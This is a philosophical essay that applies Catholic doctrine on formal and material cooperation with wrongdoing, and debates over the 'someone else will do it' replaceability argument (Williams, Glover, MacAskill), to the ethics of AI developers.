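# Cooperation with Wrongdoing and the Choices of AI Developers

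## The servant and the ladder: formal and material cooperation, proximity and scandal

In Catholic moral theology, cooperation with wrongdoing, which older books call cooperation in evil, means helping, gladly or reluctantly, with a wrong that somebody else has decided to commit. Theologians call the person who commits the wrong the principal and the person who helps the cooperator, and since about 1600 they have developed distinctions for judging when the help is itself wrong. Refusing all such help is hardly possible. The American theologian Germain Grisez observes in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* that grocers cooperate with gluttony, letter carriers with the use of pornography, and taxpayers with nuclear deterrence, which Grisez thinks evil, though he also thinks people must pay their taxes. Engineers and companies face the same problem when other people put their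 AI systems to contested uses, and the theologians' distinctions divide it into parts that can be argued about separately.

The case that shaped the doctrine is about a servant. It is number 51 of the sixty-five propositions that Pope Innocent XI condemned as too lax in 1679. The proposition held that a servant does not sin mortally (gravely enough to lose God's grace) if he knowingly lends his shoulders so that his master can climb through a window to rape a virgin, or many times carries the ladder or opens the door for him, provided he does it from fear of considerable loss. He might fear, for example, that his master would treat him badly, look at him savagely, or turn him out of the house. In the translation on Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300*, Innocent condemned the whole list "at least as scandalous and in practice pernicious".

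He gave no reasons, and several explanations fit. Perhaps a lost job and some savage looks are poor reasons for helping a rapist, and a better reason would justify it. Perhaps helping with a ladder at the window is too close to the rape. Or perhaps this sort of help is wrong whatever the servant fears. Theologians have accepted the verdict ever since but disagreed about the reason for it. In *The Servant and the Ladder*, the priest Andrew McLean Cummings traced the argument from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and concluded that nobody had settled it.

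### Liguori's definitions

Most people credit Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787) with settling the question. He founded the Redemptorist order and spent much of his adult life preaching and hearing confessions in rural southern Italy. His *Theologia moralis* began as an expanded edition of a Jesuit textbook, and in 1950 Pius XII named him patron of confessors and moral theologians.

Liguori distinguished formal from material cooperation. Formal cooperation, in Grisez's translation, "concurs in the bad will of the other" and is always sinful. Material cooperation concurs only in the other's bad action, apart from the helper's intention. It is permissible if the helper's act is good or indifferent in itself, he has a just reason for it, and that reason is proportionate to the gravity of the other's sin and to how closely his help is connected to carrying it out.

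Formal cooperation takes its name from the form of an act, which is whatever makes it the act it is. For Liguori's successors, that is chiefly the intention behind it, while the matter is the outward contribution. Grisez illustrates the difference with two police officers, George and Jane, who are ordered to keep anti-abortion campaigners away from women approaching a clinic. George has money invested in the clinic and wants the abortions to go ahead. Jane opposes abortion and obeys because she is afraid for her job. Although the two officers do the same thing, Grisez concludes that George cooperates formally in abortion and Jane only materially.

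Later textbook writers, whom theologians call the manualists, refined Liguori's idea of closeness. F. E. Klueg's encyclopedia article *Sin, Cooperation in* gives the standard terms. Cooperation is immediate when a person joins in the sinful act itself, and mediate when they help through some other act. Mediate cooperation is proximate or remote depending on how closely it is connected to the wrong. In an operation that the surgeon ought not to perform, Klueg counts the anaesthetist's help as proximate and that of the nurse who laid out the instruments as remote.

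In *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, the philosopher David Oderberg (2017) measures closeness by counting significant causal steps. His example is Victor, who sets up a distant roadblock so that William, a terrorist, can plant a bomb. Victor may finish weeks ahead and miles away, but his help is still highly proximate if all that remains is for William to put the last pieces in place. Oderberg also treats closeness as a comparison. Handing the surgeon a scalpel is proximate compared with giving the anaesthetic, which is itself proximate compared with serving the patient a meal beforehand.

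### The ladder under double effect

Oderberg's larger aim is to show that the doctrine of cooperation follows from the more general principle of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees but does not intend. Oderberg's version of the principle has four conditions, and each supplies part of the doctrine.

The act must itself be permissible. Oderberg infers that nobody may cooperate immediately in a grave wrong, even unwillingly. Joe, who takes part in a gang rape only because he fears the gang, still acts wrongly. Supplying the means is different because handing over keys, driving a car and holding a ladder are kinds of act that people ordinarily perform without fault, and Oderberg calls them morally neutral. The servant who holds the ladder therefore meets this condition. His case is weaker if he offers his shoulders for the master to climb on, because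 he then becomes part of the break-in, and if the break-in belongs to the crime, he has carried out some of the crime himself.

The bad effect must be foreseen but not intended. This condition rules out formal cooperation, since the formal cooperator helps in order that the wrong should happen. The servant of 1679 seems to help because he wants to keep his job, not because he wants the wrong to happen, and on Oderberg's account he meets this condition too.

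The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. Oderberg's example is Tom, who lends Vincent money for a people-trafficking boat in return for double the sum out of the proceeds. Tom may deplore trafficking, but his profit comes from it. The servant benefits from carrying the ladder, whether or not the master reaches the girl. Suppose instead that the master will keep him on only if the rape takes place. The bad effect is then the means to the servant's livelihood, which rules out his help without any weighing of good against bad.

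Finally, the helper must have a proportionate reason. Oderberg weighs the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help against what the helper stands to gain or lose. He also considers dispensability, since help that the principal could easily get elsewhere needs less justification. Rape is among the gravest wrongs. The servant's help is also close to it, with little but the master's climb in between, and he gives that help "many times". The servant can cite his job and his master's temper, but these fall far short of a proportionate reason.

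On this analysis, the servant's act is wrong only because his reason is not weighty enough, so a weightier reason could in principle justify it. Innocent probably would not have accepted that.

### Changing the facts

Suppose the servant wants the crime to happen because he has a grudge against the girl's family. His outward actions are the same, but he is now a formal cooperator. No reason justifies formal cooperation, so wages, threats and closeness no longer matter, and neither does whether the master would have managed without him.

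Now suppose he is not a servant but a tradesman who sold the master a ladder last week. His cooperation is much easier to justify. Joseph Delany's old encyclopedia article *Accomplice*, which Catholic Answers republished in 2019, treats the sale of a revolver "in an ordinary business transaction" as material cooperation even if the buyer shoots himself with it, and Klueg takes the same view of whiskey that a customer buys to get drunk. Such goods have other uses, and the seller has a reason for selling them that doesn't depend on the buyer's plans. The ordinary tradesman is helped by his ignorance and by the many harmless uses of ladders. The week's delay does not excuse him, since Victor's roadblock was weeks old too. A seller who knew exactly which window the ladder was for, and when, would be about as close to the rape as the servant who carries it, and the price of a ladder is a weaker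 reason than a livelihood. *Co-operation In Evil* (1994), by the Dominican Anthony Fisher, reports a similar distinction among traditional authors, who allowed a merchant to sell a thing with good or indifferent uses while knowing that someone might misuse it, but forbade the sale of an object that serves no purpose but sin.

Finally, suppose the master holds a knife to the servant's throat. Proposition 51 mentions nothing worse than dismissal and ill treatment, so Innocent's condemnation does not settle this case. The traditional authors Fisher discusses excused a locksmith whom robbers force at gunpoint to open a bank's safe and carry out the money. Grisez explains that ordinarily only a dishonest employee would hand over the cash, but the gun gives an honest one a reason to do so, and the same outward behaviour now carries out the decent choice of staying alive. The robbers take money,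 however, and many manualists who excused immediate help under threat did so only when the harm was to property, not to a person's life or bodily integrity. If lending his shoulders counts as immediate help, the servant does wrong under that rule even at knifepoint.

Carrying the ladder is harder to judge. If the servant's help is material, his life must be weighed against her violation, and Oderberg's criteria give no automatic answer. A servant who considered her point of view would find it hard to go on carrying the ladder. If his help is formal, there is nothing to weigh. Liguori's handbook for confessors lists keeping lookout for an assassin among the acts that not even fear of death excuses. Grisez holds that duress lessens a person's guilt for such an act, but that the act is still wrong.

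So for the servant at knifepoint nearly everything depends on whether an unwilling helper can cooperate formally.

### Helping with what one abhors

Grisez thinks he can, and this is one of his two main additions to Liguori. In his example, Christine manages a temporary staffing agency called Dependable Interim Employees. A large firm, Universal Appliance, offers her a contract but expects the agency to have "hostesses" available who will provide sexual services. Christine wants nothing to do with prostitution, so an executive suggests that she just arrange for an escort service to supply the women. The firm will call the escorts directly, the contract will not mention hostesses, and Christine's agency will only pass along the bills and payments. She feels that this puts enough distance between her and the prostitution, and she signs.

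Grisez judges that she cooperates formally in prostitution. She disapproves of it and it disgusts her, but her arrangement works only if the escort service does its part, so she intends that it do so as her means of winning the legitimate work. A person intends the steps of his own plan, including those he would rather avoid.

A helper can cooperate formally without sharing the whole of the principal's purpose. Grisez imagines Angela, a crime boss who wants to burn down a rival's warehouse for revenge. Tony, who works there, tells her when some highly flammable goods will arrive, because he enjoys watching fires. Tony does not care about revenge, but he cooperates formally because he and Angela both intend the fire.

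Fisher, drawing on Grisez, holds that one cooperates formally by sharing the principal's wrong aim or by making the principal's wrongdoing a means to some aim of one's own. Tom's trafficking loan fits the second description well, though Oderberg classifies it as material cooperation that fails the means condition. Both men forbid the loan, so the label makes no practical difference in that case.

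Helen Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, extends the idea to cases where the motive is admirable. Someone who advises a violent criminal to shoot only at the legs is trying to save a life. Watt still counts this as formal cooperation, because the adviser intends the criminal to do something wrong, even if it is less wrong than what he had planned. In her view, it would have been fine to tell him what not to do.

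Grisez gives the example of a secretary, Helen, whose employer's letters sometimes contain lies. If she types them and corrects the grammar, her cooperation may be material. When she suggests wording that makes a lie more convincing, she has begun to intend that the lie succeed. Likewise, a servant who puts the ladder where his master tells him to might say that he intends only to obey, but once he recommends the window with the broken latch, he is trying to get his master in.

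### What it is to share a bad will

Not everyone accepts this defence of the obedient servant. The dispute is partly over how to translate Liguori's statement that formal cooperation *concurrit ad* the bad will of the other. Grisez translates the phrase as "concurs in" and takes it to mean agreement, so help is formal if and only if helper and principal share some bad intention. The Jesuit philosopher Kevin Flannery, in his 2021 lecture *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, translates it as "contributes to". On that reading, a helper can also cooperate formally by contributing to the other's bad will without sharing the intention.

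Flannery's evidence is one of Liguori's own cases. Liguori says a servant may never write or carry love letters to his master's concubine, even out of grave fear, because he would be cooperating formally by fostering his master's lust. Yet this servant acts from fear and need not want the affair. Flannery explains the verdict by describing a scene. An abortionist intends the killing, but also the arrangement of the instruments on the tray and everything else that gets its sense from what he means to do. A medical student who opposes abortion but hands over the instruments to avoid failing an internship has entered that scene. A receptionist outside, who keeps people out of the room as he would during any procedure and has never thought seriously about abortion, has not entered it. By this test the servant at the window resembles the medical student, and Flannery notes that the love letters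 case closely parallels Proposition 51.

This is a persuasive reading of Liguori, but the theory has problems, some of which Flannery points out himself. Liguori held that delivering small gifts to a prostitute for one's master is intrinsically evil, but elsewhere that holding a ladder for a thief is "truly indifferent", and it is not obvious what distinguishes the two acts. Liguori also held that one man's wickedness cannot make another's indifferent act intrinsically evil. On that principle, the medical student, who only passes instruments, ought to be a material cooperator after all.

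Several writers take a middle position and judge what a person intends by the facts of the case. Klueg calls help formal when its only purpose is to make the sin possible, as when someone fetches and sets up a ladder for a burglar. Klueg thinks such a helper cannot reasonably deny sharing the thief's intention. Thomistica's 2012 blog post *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* makes the same argument: a shopkeeper who gives free merchandise to a mafia enforcer cannot make it a sales promotion by thinking of it as one. Dominic Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, asks whether what the helper chooses coincides with something bad that the principal wills. A subordinate in a car company who has devices for cheating emissions tests installed because she fears for her job cooperates formally, since installing them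 is exactly what her boss decided to do. The sales department, which sells the cars, cooperates materially.

Farrell's test gives a clear answer when the helper does the wrong act himself on another person's orders. It is less clear for the ladder, because one can describe the servant's intention as getting a ladder to a wall or as getting his master into a bedroom. Under the second description, his intention coincides with a step in the master's plan. Klueg and Thomistica would not accept the first description, and it does sound like an excuse when the servant is under that window at night and knows his master's purpose.

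Grisez argues persuasively that an outward act does not by itself show its author's intention. His example is Jesus carrying his own cross to Calvary, which in the circumstances served only to bring about an unjust execution and was itself part of the injustice. If contributing to a wrong in this way were enough to make someone a formal cooperator, Jesus would be one. Grisez also criticizes an appendix that the US Catholic bishops attached to their health care directives in 1994. The bishops described "implicit" formal cooperation, in which a helper denies sharing the wrongdoer's object but nothing else distinguishes the helper's object from the wrongdoer's. They added that immediate material cooperation without duress is equivalent to implicit formal cooperation. Grisez says they contradicted themselves, since they had defined formal and material cooperation as opposites.

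Flannery's own solution is to return to Thomas Aquinas, and he counts it in Aquinas's favour that he wrote no treatise on cooperation. For Aquinas, no deliberate act is morally indifferent once all its circumstances are considered, and intention is only one of those circumstances. The servant therefore cannot defend himself by saying that holding a ladder is a neutral act. In discussing what people owe after a theft, Aquinas asks who caused the injustice and to what degree. This question brings in the injured person, whom the debate over Proposition 51 mostly left out, though theologians discussed at length how the servant stood toward his master. Flannery observes that she never appears in such analyses, whereas for Aquinas the injustice done to her, and how someone might repair it, is a main concern.

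The choice of theory can change the answer, as a dispute over American health insurance shows. Federal rules under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required employers' plans to cover contraceptives, and the Little Sisters of the Poor, a Catholic order, refused. The government let them opt out by certifying their objection, after which the insurer would arrange the coverage itself. Oderberg thinks that signing would hardly have been cooperation. He compares it to a pacifist registering as a conscientious objector, knowing that the army will draft someone else. Flannery, reasoning from Aquinas, thinks the sisters would have set the process in motion and so been closer to the principal. He has some support from the paperwork, since the original form's text identified it as an instrument under which the plan operated. Oderberg's comparison still seems stronger on the main issue, because the coverage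 came from the law and the insurer, and the sisters' signature registered their refusal to supply it.

### Side effects and scandal

Grisez also adds to Liguori's test, which asked for a reason proportionate to the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help. He replies that the helper must compare his reason for helping with all the reasons for refusing, only some of which come from the wrong itself. Three groups of people may be worse off if he helps.

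Cooperation can also harm the helper. Pedro buys produce for a grocery chain from growers who mistreat migrant workers, and he chooses only on quality and price. He does not intend the mistreatment. But over the years it comes to seem less important to him, and when he finally wants to speak against it, nobody takes him seriously because he is still buying from those growers. Repetition makes this worse, so the servant's having helped "many times" in the 1679 text counts against him separately from how bad any one night was.

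Cooperation also harms the wrongdoer, because respectable help reassures him and success gives him less reason to stop. It affects third parties too. Some of Pedro's relatives work in those fields, and Grisez thinks that family harmony might oblige Pedro to give up a job he could otherwise keep. Victims tend to see the people who helped the wrongdoer as part of what happened to them.

Grisez thinks closeness matters only as a fair sign of these effects, since close helpers are usually more likely to become hardened, to encourage the wrongdoer and to mislead onlookers. Where closeness is not a reliable sign of them, as with the cross, he does not count it. He departs here from the manualists, and from Oderberg, for whom closeness shows how far a helper partakes in the principal's guilt.

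Scandal, one of the harms to third parties, means in theology leading another person to do wrong, whether or not anyone is shocked. Klueg distinguishes it from cooperation by whether the other person has already decided to do the wrong. A servant who tells his master about the girl and the low window before the master has thought of either gives scandal. If he fetches the ladder once the master has decided, he cooperates.

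Scandal and cooperation are easy to confuse, and Grisez admits that in an earlier volume he wrongly counted one kind of scandal as formal cooperation. He traces part of the confusion to a medieval list of nine ways of contributing to another person's injustice, including commanding it, advising it, aiding it and keeping silent about it. Medieval authors drew up the list to decide who owed restitution. Later writers called all nine "modes of cooperation", although someone who commands or advises a wrong leads another person into it.

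Cooperation can also cause scandal as a side effect. Grisez gives the example of medical residents who must choose between their careers and helping with procedures they think wrong. Their own help might be excusable. But other staff, who would lose little by refusing, may see them give in and do the same, and Grisez thinks this alone might oblige the residents to refuse. Flannery is less strict about acts that only look wrong, and would rather explain clearly why they are not wrong than give them up. That seems right when the audience will listen, but an explanation is much less use to a kitchen boy who sees the older servant carrying the ladder.

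### Proportion without a scale

Counting all these effects makes the weighing more complete but harder to check. Critics have long said that "proportionate reason" can be made to justify whatever the helper already wanted to do. Delany, who thought the principles plain, conceded that judging proportion was "a fruitful source of perplexity", and Klueg warned that self-interest distorts the judgement and advised asking a confessor. The theologian Albino Barrera counts the doctrine's need for further criteria to establish whether an act is proportionate as a deficiency. Farrell answers that any piece of applied ethics depends on a wider moral theory, and that nobody offered this one as a complete morality. This is fair, but it doesn't help a person decide whether his reason is good enough.

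Oderberg meets the objection more directly. He quotes Aristotle's advice not to expect more precision than the subject allows, and he argues that the criteria still settle a good deal. Michael, who supplies the essential weapon for a murder to avoid a mild loss of face with his gang, is clearly not justified. Jenny, a council employee, clearly is justified when she will be dismissed unless she finds someone to repair a shredder, which her employer means to use to destroy evidence of a petty offence. Other cases can be ordered between these two, because the helper must have more at stake when the wrong is graver or the help is closer or harder to replace. Oderberg thinks someone in real doubt should refuse. He does not claim that his way of judging proportion is the only plausible one, and he does not answer total scepticism about such judgements.

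Grisez goes further and denies that a worker's wages can be weighed against a stranger's injury at all, because he thinks the two have no common unit. The helper should instead compare the arguments for and against helping and see whether one is plainly stronger. If neither is, Grisez suggests looking for motives that are not reasons, as when a woman finds that she stays in a compromised job for the company of two friends she could just as well see in the evenings. The helper can also apply the Golden Rule to each person affected. If the matter is still unclear, either course may be acceptable. Fisher accepts that two reasonable people of good will may therefore act differently.

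These replies answer the charge that the test is empty, but they do not show that it constrains anyone much in intermediate cases, and Oderberg's best worked example suggests that it may not. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) the US Supreme Court excused a family company from the contraceptive coverage rule. Oderberg applies his scheme to the case, assuming for argument's sake that the drugs in question are wrong. The company's help would have been material, mediate and fairly proximate. It would also have been dispensable, since employees could have obtained the drugs fairly easily without it, and refusing exposed the firm to penalties that might eventually have closed it. Oderberg concludes that the owners were right to refuse because the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help outweigh the other factors. Someone who gave more weight to how easily the help could be replaced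 could accept all his criteria and still conclude that the owners should have paid for the coverage.

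## A chemist's job offer: the argument that someone else will do it

Oderberg gave some weight to the fact that Hobby Lobby's employees could get the drugs without the company's help, but not enough to change his verdict. Many people would have given it far more. If a wrong will happen whether or not one helps, refusing seems to achieve nothing except keeping one's own hands clean. Philosophers often test this idea with the story of George, a chemist, from Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*. In that book, J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and Bernard Williams attacked it. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results.

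George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His poor health rules out some jobs. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he isn't too keen on them himself, but that George's refusal won't make the job or the laboratory go away. He says the job will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. He admits in confidence that this rival alarms him, which is partly why he wants George to take the job.

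The older man is using the replacement argument, which has four steps:

1. An act is wrong only if it leads to a worse outcome than refusing would.
2. If George refuses, somebody else will do the same work and at least as much harm.
3. So George's accepting will not lead to a worse outcome.
4. So it is not wrong for George to accept.

Since the rival is keener, a consequentialist can go further and conclude that George ought to take the job. Williams thinks utilitarians must accept this conclusion and find it obvious.

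Politicians use the argument too. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, who said in 2002 that if Britain shut down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". The article replies that consequentialists must call an act with bad consequences wrong, whatever other people would have done. That is a mistake, because consequentialists compare an act with its alternatives, and Blair was describing what would happen if Britain stopped supplying arms.

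### When accepting does less harm

Williams gave no numbers, but a few make it easier to see what the argument depends on. Suppose George would cause 100 units of harm if he took the post, and the rival would cause 120. Let *p* be the probability that the rival fills the post if George refuses. The expected harm is then 100 units if George accepts and 120*p* if he refuses, so the expected difference is 100 − 120*p*.

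The older chemist says the rival is certain to get the job, so *p* is 1 and accepting saves 20 units. If *p* is 0.9, refusal leads to an expected 108 units, and accepting still saves 8. If *p* is 0.5, refusal leads to an expected 60, and accepting adds 40. The two choices have the same expected total when 120*p* equals 100, which makes *p* about 0.83.

The break-even probability is the harm George would do divided by the harm the substitute would do. If the substitute would do as much harm as George, it is 1, so accepting can never reduce the harm, and it adds none only if a replacement is certain. If the substitute is slightly worse and would do 105 units of harm to George's 100, George has to be more than 95 per cent sure of being replaced for accepting to reduce the harm. So it matters a great deal whether the older chemist knows that someone worse will take the job or only that someone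 will, which is much easier to know.

George could also work badly on purpose to reduce the harm he did. If he kept it to 60 units, accepting would do less expected harm than refusing whenever the probability that someone else would take the job was above a half.

### Glover on making no difference

The Oxford philosopher Jonathan Glover took up the argument two years after Williams, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He begins by pointing out how much it would excuse, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, to supervise a gas chamber or to be chief torturer for the South African police. Most people don't take the argument seriously in those cases, but Glover finds it hard to refute, especially for anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly on consequences.

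Glover separates the argument that someone else will do it from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter, which he thinks is usually a bad argument. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so they tie the villagers up, and each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. Every bowl held a hundred beans, so the villagers again go hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. An engineer who is one of a thousand people on a project therefore can't dismiss a thousandth of the harm as nothing. George's case needs a different answer, because his contribution would be large and the claim is that somebody else would make it instead.

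Glover, drawing on David Lyons, rejects the obvious reply, which is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. He argues that the answer depends on how one describes what everybody is doing. If all scientists worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But George is a scientist whose refusal would only mean that someone equally qualified took the job, and if every scientist in that position accepted, the results would be the same as if they all refused. Some philosophers limit how much of other people's behaviour one may include in the description. Glover replies that they are then recommending acts with worse results, because what other people do affects the results. For example, a country that disarmed because universal disarmament would be good might be destroyed.

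Glover thinks it more promising to count everything that follows from George's decision. If George refuses, he can look for more useful research, while the other candidates probably don't choose their work by its usefulness. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. Even if anyone who takes the job has that effect, George would have refused on principle, whereas a disappointed candidate would only complain about the shortage of scientific jobs. Refusing would also let George campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and works slowly on purpose, he has to deceive his employer every day, and Glover thinks such deception is hard to confine to one part of a life.

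Williams had considered effects of this kind and dismissed them. He says that George is not a public enough figure for his example to count for much, and that George's misery in the job shouldn't count either. If accepting is best, then feeling bad about it is irrational by utilitarian standards. If a utilitarian gives weight to feelings that he thinks rest on a mistake, then a prejudiced majority's discomfort at the mere sight of a harmless minority might justify removing that minority.

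This is a good argument against counting George's disgust as a harm in itself, but it doesn't answer Glover's point that a man who despises himself may stop behaving well in other ways. Glover also has the better case on George's example. At a probability of 0.9, accepting the job saves only 8 of 108 units, so even a small influence on a few colleagues could change whether he should accept.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Refusals could work the same way, with each one making the work look a little less respectable and the next refusal a little easier. Nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, but a consequentialist has to allow for the possibility. Glover adds that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures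 are less".

He concedes that this doesn't always support the ordinary verdict. Bertrand Russell's refusal would have mattered a great deal, but most people's would not. For a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and hardly any chance of other work, the side effects may be too weak. In such cases Glover accepts the replacement argument. He adds that it may sometimes be better not to publicise this, since most people tend to favour themselves and would misuse the argument. He says he is hiding this conclusion at the end of the essay.

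An individual might be able to keep such a reason to himself, but a company that gives it to its staff and customers would, by Glover's own reasoning, have to count the effect of teaching others to use it.

### Delay, price and the next man along

The best version of the replacement argument includes all of this. It is an attempt to estimate how much difference refusing makes, rather than a claim that it makes none.

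If the probability that a rival takes the job is 0.9, refusal leads to an expected 108 units. But the laboratory would need time to find the rival. If it lost half a year of a ten-year job, the rival would do 114 units instead of 120, and the expected figure would fall to 102.6. Refusals also raise wages. If the laboratory had to offer a higher salary and so had less to spend on equipment, the rival might do another 2 units less, in which case the expected figure would be 100.8 and accepting would save less than one unit.

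The effect of George's example is easy to overrate, because a colleague who follows him and turns down a similar job is replaceable too. If that job would do 100 units of harm whoever held it, and has a 0.9 chance of being filled anyway, the colleague's refusal prevents 10 units of expected harm rather than 100. A one in ten chance of influencing such a colleague therefore prevents one unit. Subtracting that unit leaves 99.8 units of expected harm if George refuses, so accepting adds 0.2.

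The quality of the substitute has a bigger effect than any of these. The figure of 120 rests on the older chemist's opinion of one man. If there is a 50% chance that the post would go to an ordinary chemist who did 100 units of harm, the average is 110, and the expected harm from refusing is 99 units, even before counting delay.

These numbers are invented, and real ones could just as well favour accepting. George might find a chance to change the laboratory's direction, and his family would certainly be better off. But nobody could estimate any of the quantities to within a few units, and an error of that size could reverse the answer. People who say that somebody else would do it have usually estimated only the chance of replacement, and treated it as certain.

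Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticizes the simple comparison between oneself and one's replacement, arguing that each replacement sets off another. Suppose the rival is sure to get George's post if George refuses, so that accepting seems to save 20 units of harm. If George accepts, the rival might join a second weapons laboratory and displace an ordinary chemist there. The two laboratories would then do 220 units of harm between them, 100 at George's and 120 at the other. If George refused, they would also do 220, with the figures reversed. Accepting would then save nothing, because the rival whose zeal worries the older chemist would only have moved to another laboratory. If the rival left weapons research altogether, the saving would be real. Christiano (2013), in *Replaceability*, also considers how taking a job affects the labour market and other parts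 of the economy.

Finally, the probability of replacement depends on what other candidates believe. The rival might be as reluctant as George and have heard the same argument from the older chemist. Each would then accept the job because he believes the other would otherwise take it, and each would be right, but only because they both found the argument convincing. Two AI developers who each justify their work by pointing to the other may be in the same position.

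### Replaceability as career advice

The same reasoning has a more modest use in estimating how much difference a person makes by doing a job. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations has not necessarily saved a hundred lives, because another surgeon would probably have done many of them. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, defines replaceability as how much a job's impact would change if the next most likely candidate held it.

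The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), one of the movement's founders, drew a more radical conclusion in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He begins with a case in which nobody has to do anything wrong. Sophie, a graduate, could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she doesn't, the charity will hire someone who saves nine, so she would add one life a week. If she took a lucrative job and gave most of her salary away, almost all the good her donations did would be extra, because whoever else got the job would probably give little.

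MacAskill then extends the argument to jobs with a moral reason against them, such as engineering for an oil company. Someone will do that job anyway. Sophie cares about the climate and might emit slightly less than her replacement, and she will donate far more. If the people hurt most by climate change knew all this, he argues, they would all ask her to take the job. Speculating in wheat is harder to defend, because she would make different trades from her replacement and hurt different people. But the harm would be a side effect that she doesn't intend, and he thinks a large enough benefit, or a reduction in the total harm, could justify it.

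His own charity example raises a problem because it assumes that employers choose reasonably well, so the person they hire is a bit better at the job than the next candidate. If oil companies choose as well as charities do, the engineer they hire will be slightly better at producing oil. If Sophie would do 100 units of harm and her replacement 90, accepting the job would add harm however likely she was to be replaced. She could avoid this by working less well, but someone who wants a high salary to give away needs to be good at the job. Her donations might still outweigh the extra harm, but then the case for taking the job would depend on the donations as well as on her replaceability.

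MacAskill's main example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another owner would have. MacAskill challenges anyone who objects to harmful careers to explain why Schindler was right. One can answer that Schindler was sabotaging the work and rescuing some of the regime's victims. An engineer who does the job as well as anyone else and gives to a good cause is doing something rather different.

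MacAskill does not apply the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, including those of hit men, concentration camp guards and child traffickers. This is partly because he thinks a morally sensitive person could not do such work for long, and that trying it would discredit giving in general. He also thinks there are much stronger reasons against these careers that don't depend on consequences. Hit men are replaceable too, so something other than replaceability must separate them from oil engineers.

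A post on the Uehiro Centre's blog cites a critic named Allen, who says he worked on Wall Street for more than thirty years. Allen said the participants in the mortgage securitization industry would have to give away more than they had ever made to undo the harm they caused. This is a powerful point about the industry but a weaker one against MacAskill, who asks what one more trader adds and thinks another trader would have done much the same. In practice the advice became more cautious, and by July 2015, 80,000 Hours, the careers organization MacAskill co-founded, thought that only a small proportion of people should earn money to give away as a long-term career.

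### George's integrity

Williams accepts that the outcome may be better if George takes the job, but he still thinks George should refuse.

Williams argues that consequentialists care about which states of affairs come about, and not in itself about who brings them about. They must therefore hold George as responsible for what the rival will do if George refuses as for what he does himself, a view Williams calls the doctrine of negative responsibility. But people have commitments, by which Williams means projects and causes they take seriously enough to build a life around, and opposing chemical warfare may be one of George's. A utilitarian can count the satisfaction George gets from this commitment along with everyone else's satisfactions, but if the total favours taking the job, George has to drop the commitment. Williams finds it absurd to ask this of George just because other people's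 projects have tipped the sum. It would make him a channel for everyone's projects, his own included, and his actions would no longer come from his own convictions. Williams says that utilitarianism is in this literal sense an attack on George's integrity.

Williams compares George with Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, but denies that this is obvious. He suggests it may matter that the captives are actual people standing in front of Jim, while George's possible victims are not. The share of the harm each man can prevent may also matter. Jim can prevent 95 per cent of the deaths, whereas George, on the figures above, can prevent about 17 per cent of the harm even if the rival is certain to replace him.

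In his Nobel lecture, the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle and thinks it shows too much concern for one's own virtue. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose angel starts to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover says that people who refuse on principle may have admirable characters and still have chosen wrongly.

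Williams had anticipated the charge of self-indulgence. He argued that George refuses because he thinks accepting would be wrong, and that his bad feeling comes from that belief. Anyone who treats the feeling as mere discomfort is already looking at it as a utilitarian would. Glover grants that there is something in this but doesn't think people lose their identity whenever they overrule a moral feeling. Someone may recoil at an experiment on animals, think about what it does for medicine, and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. An atheist who went to church throughout childhood may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday morning and be right to ignore the feeling. Glover also objects that the Solzhenitsyn principle depends on a doubtful distinction between causing harm and knowingly letting it happen.

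MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but argues that many graduates have no deep commitment against the career in question. Others may be mistaken about what their commitment requires. A climate campaigner, for example, might do more for the climate from inside an oil company. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm he hated to support Karl Marx. He thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by resigning.

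Engels is a good counterexample to the idea that integrity always requires keeping away. George's case is different because he opposes the very thing he would be making. The harder problem for Williams is that the integrity objection protects only people who already oppose the work. The zealous rival can take the job without compromising his integrity. If something is wrong with the research itself, the objection doesn't explain what it is.

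### Dispensable helpers

Catholic writers begin with the wrong and the helper's connection to it, so they can criticize the rival as well as George. They also considered the older chemist's point long before anyone called it replaceability. Grisez notes that Liguori briefly mentioned that the case for helping depends partly on whether refusing would prevent the wrong.

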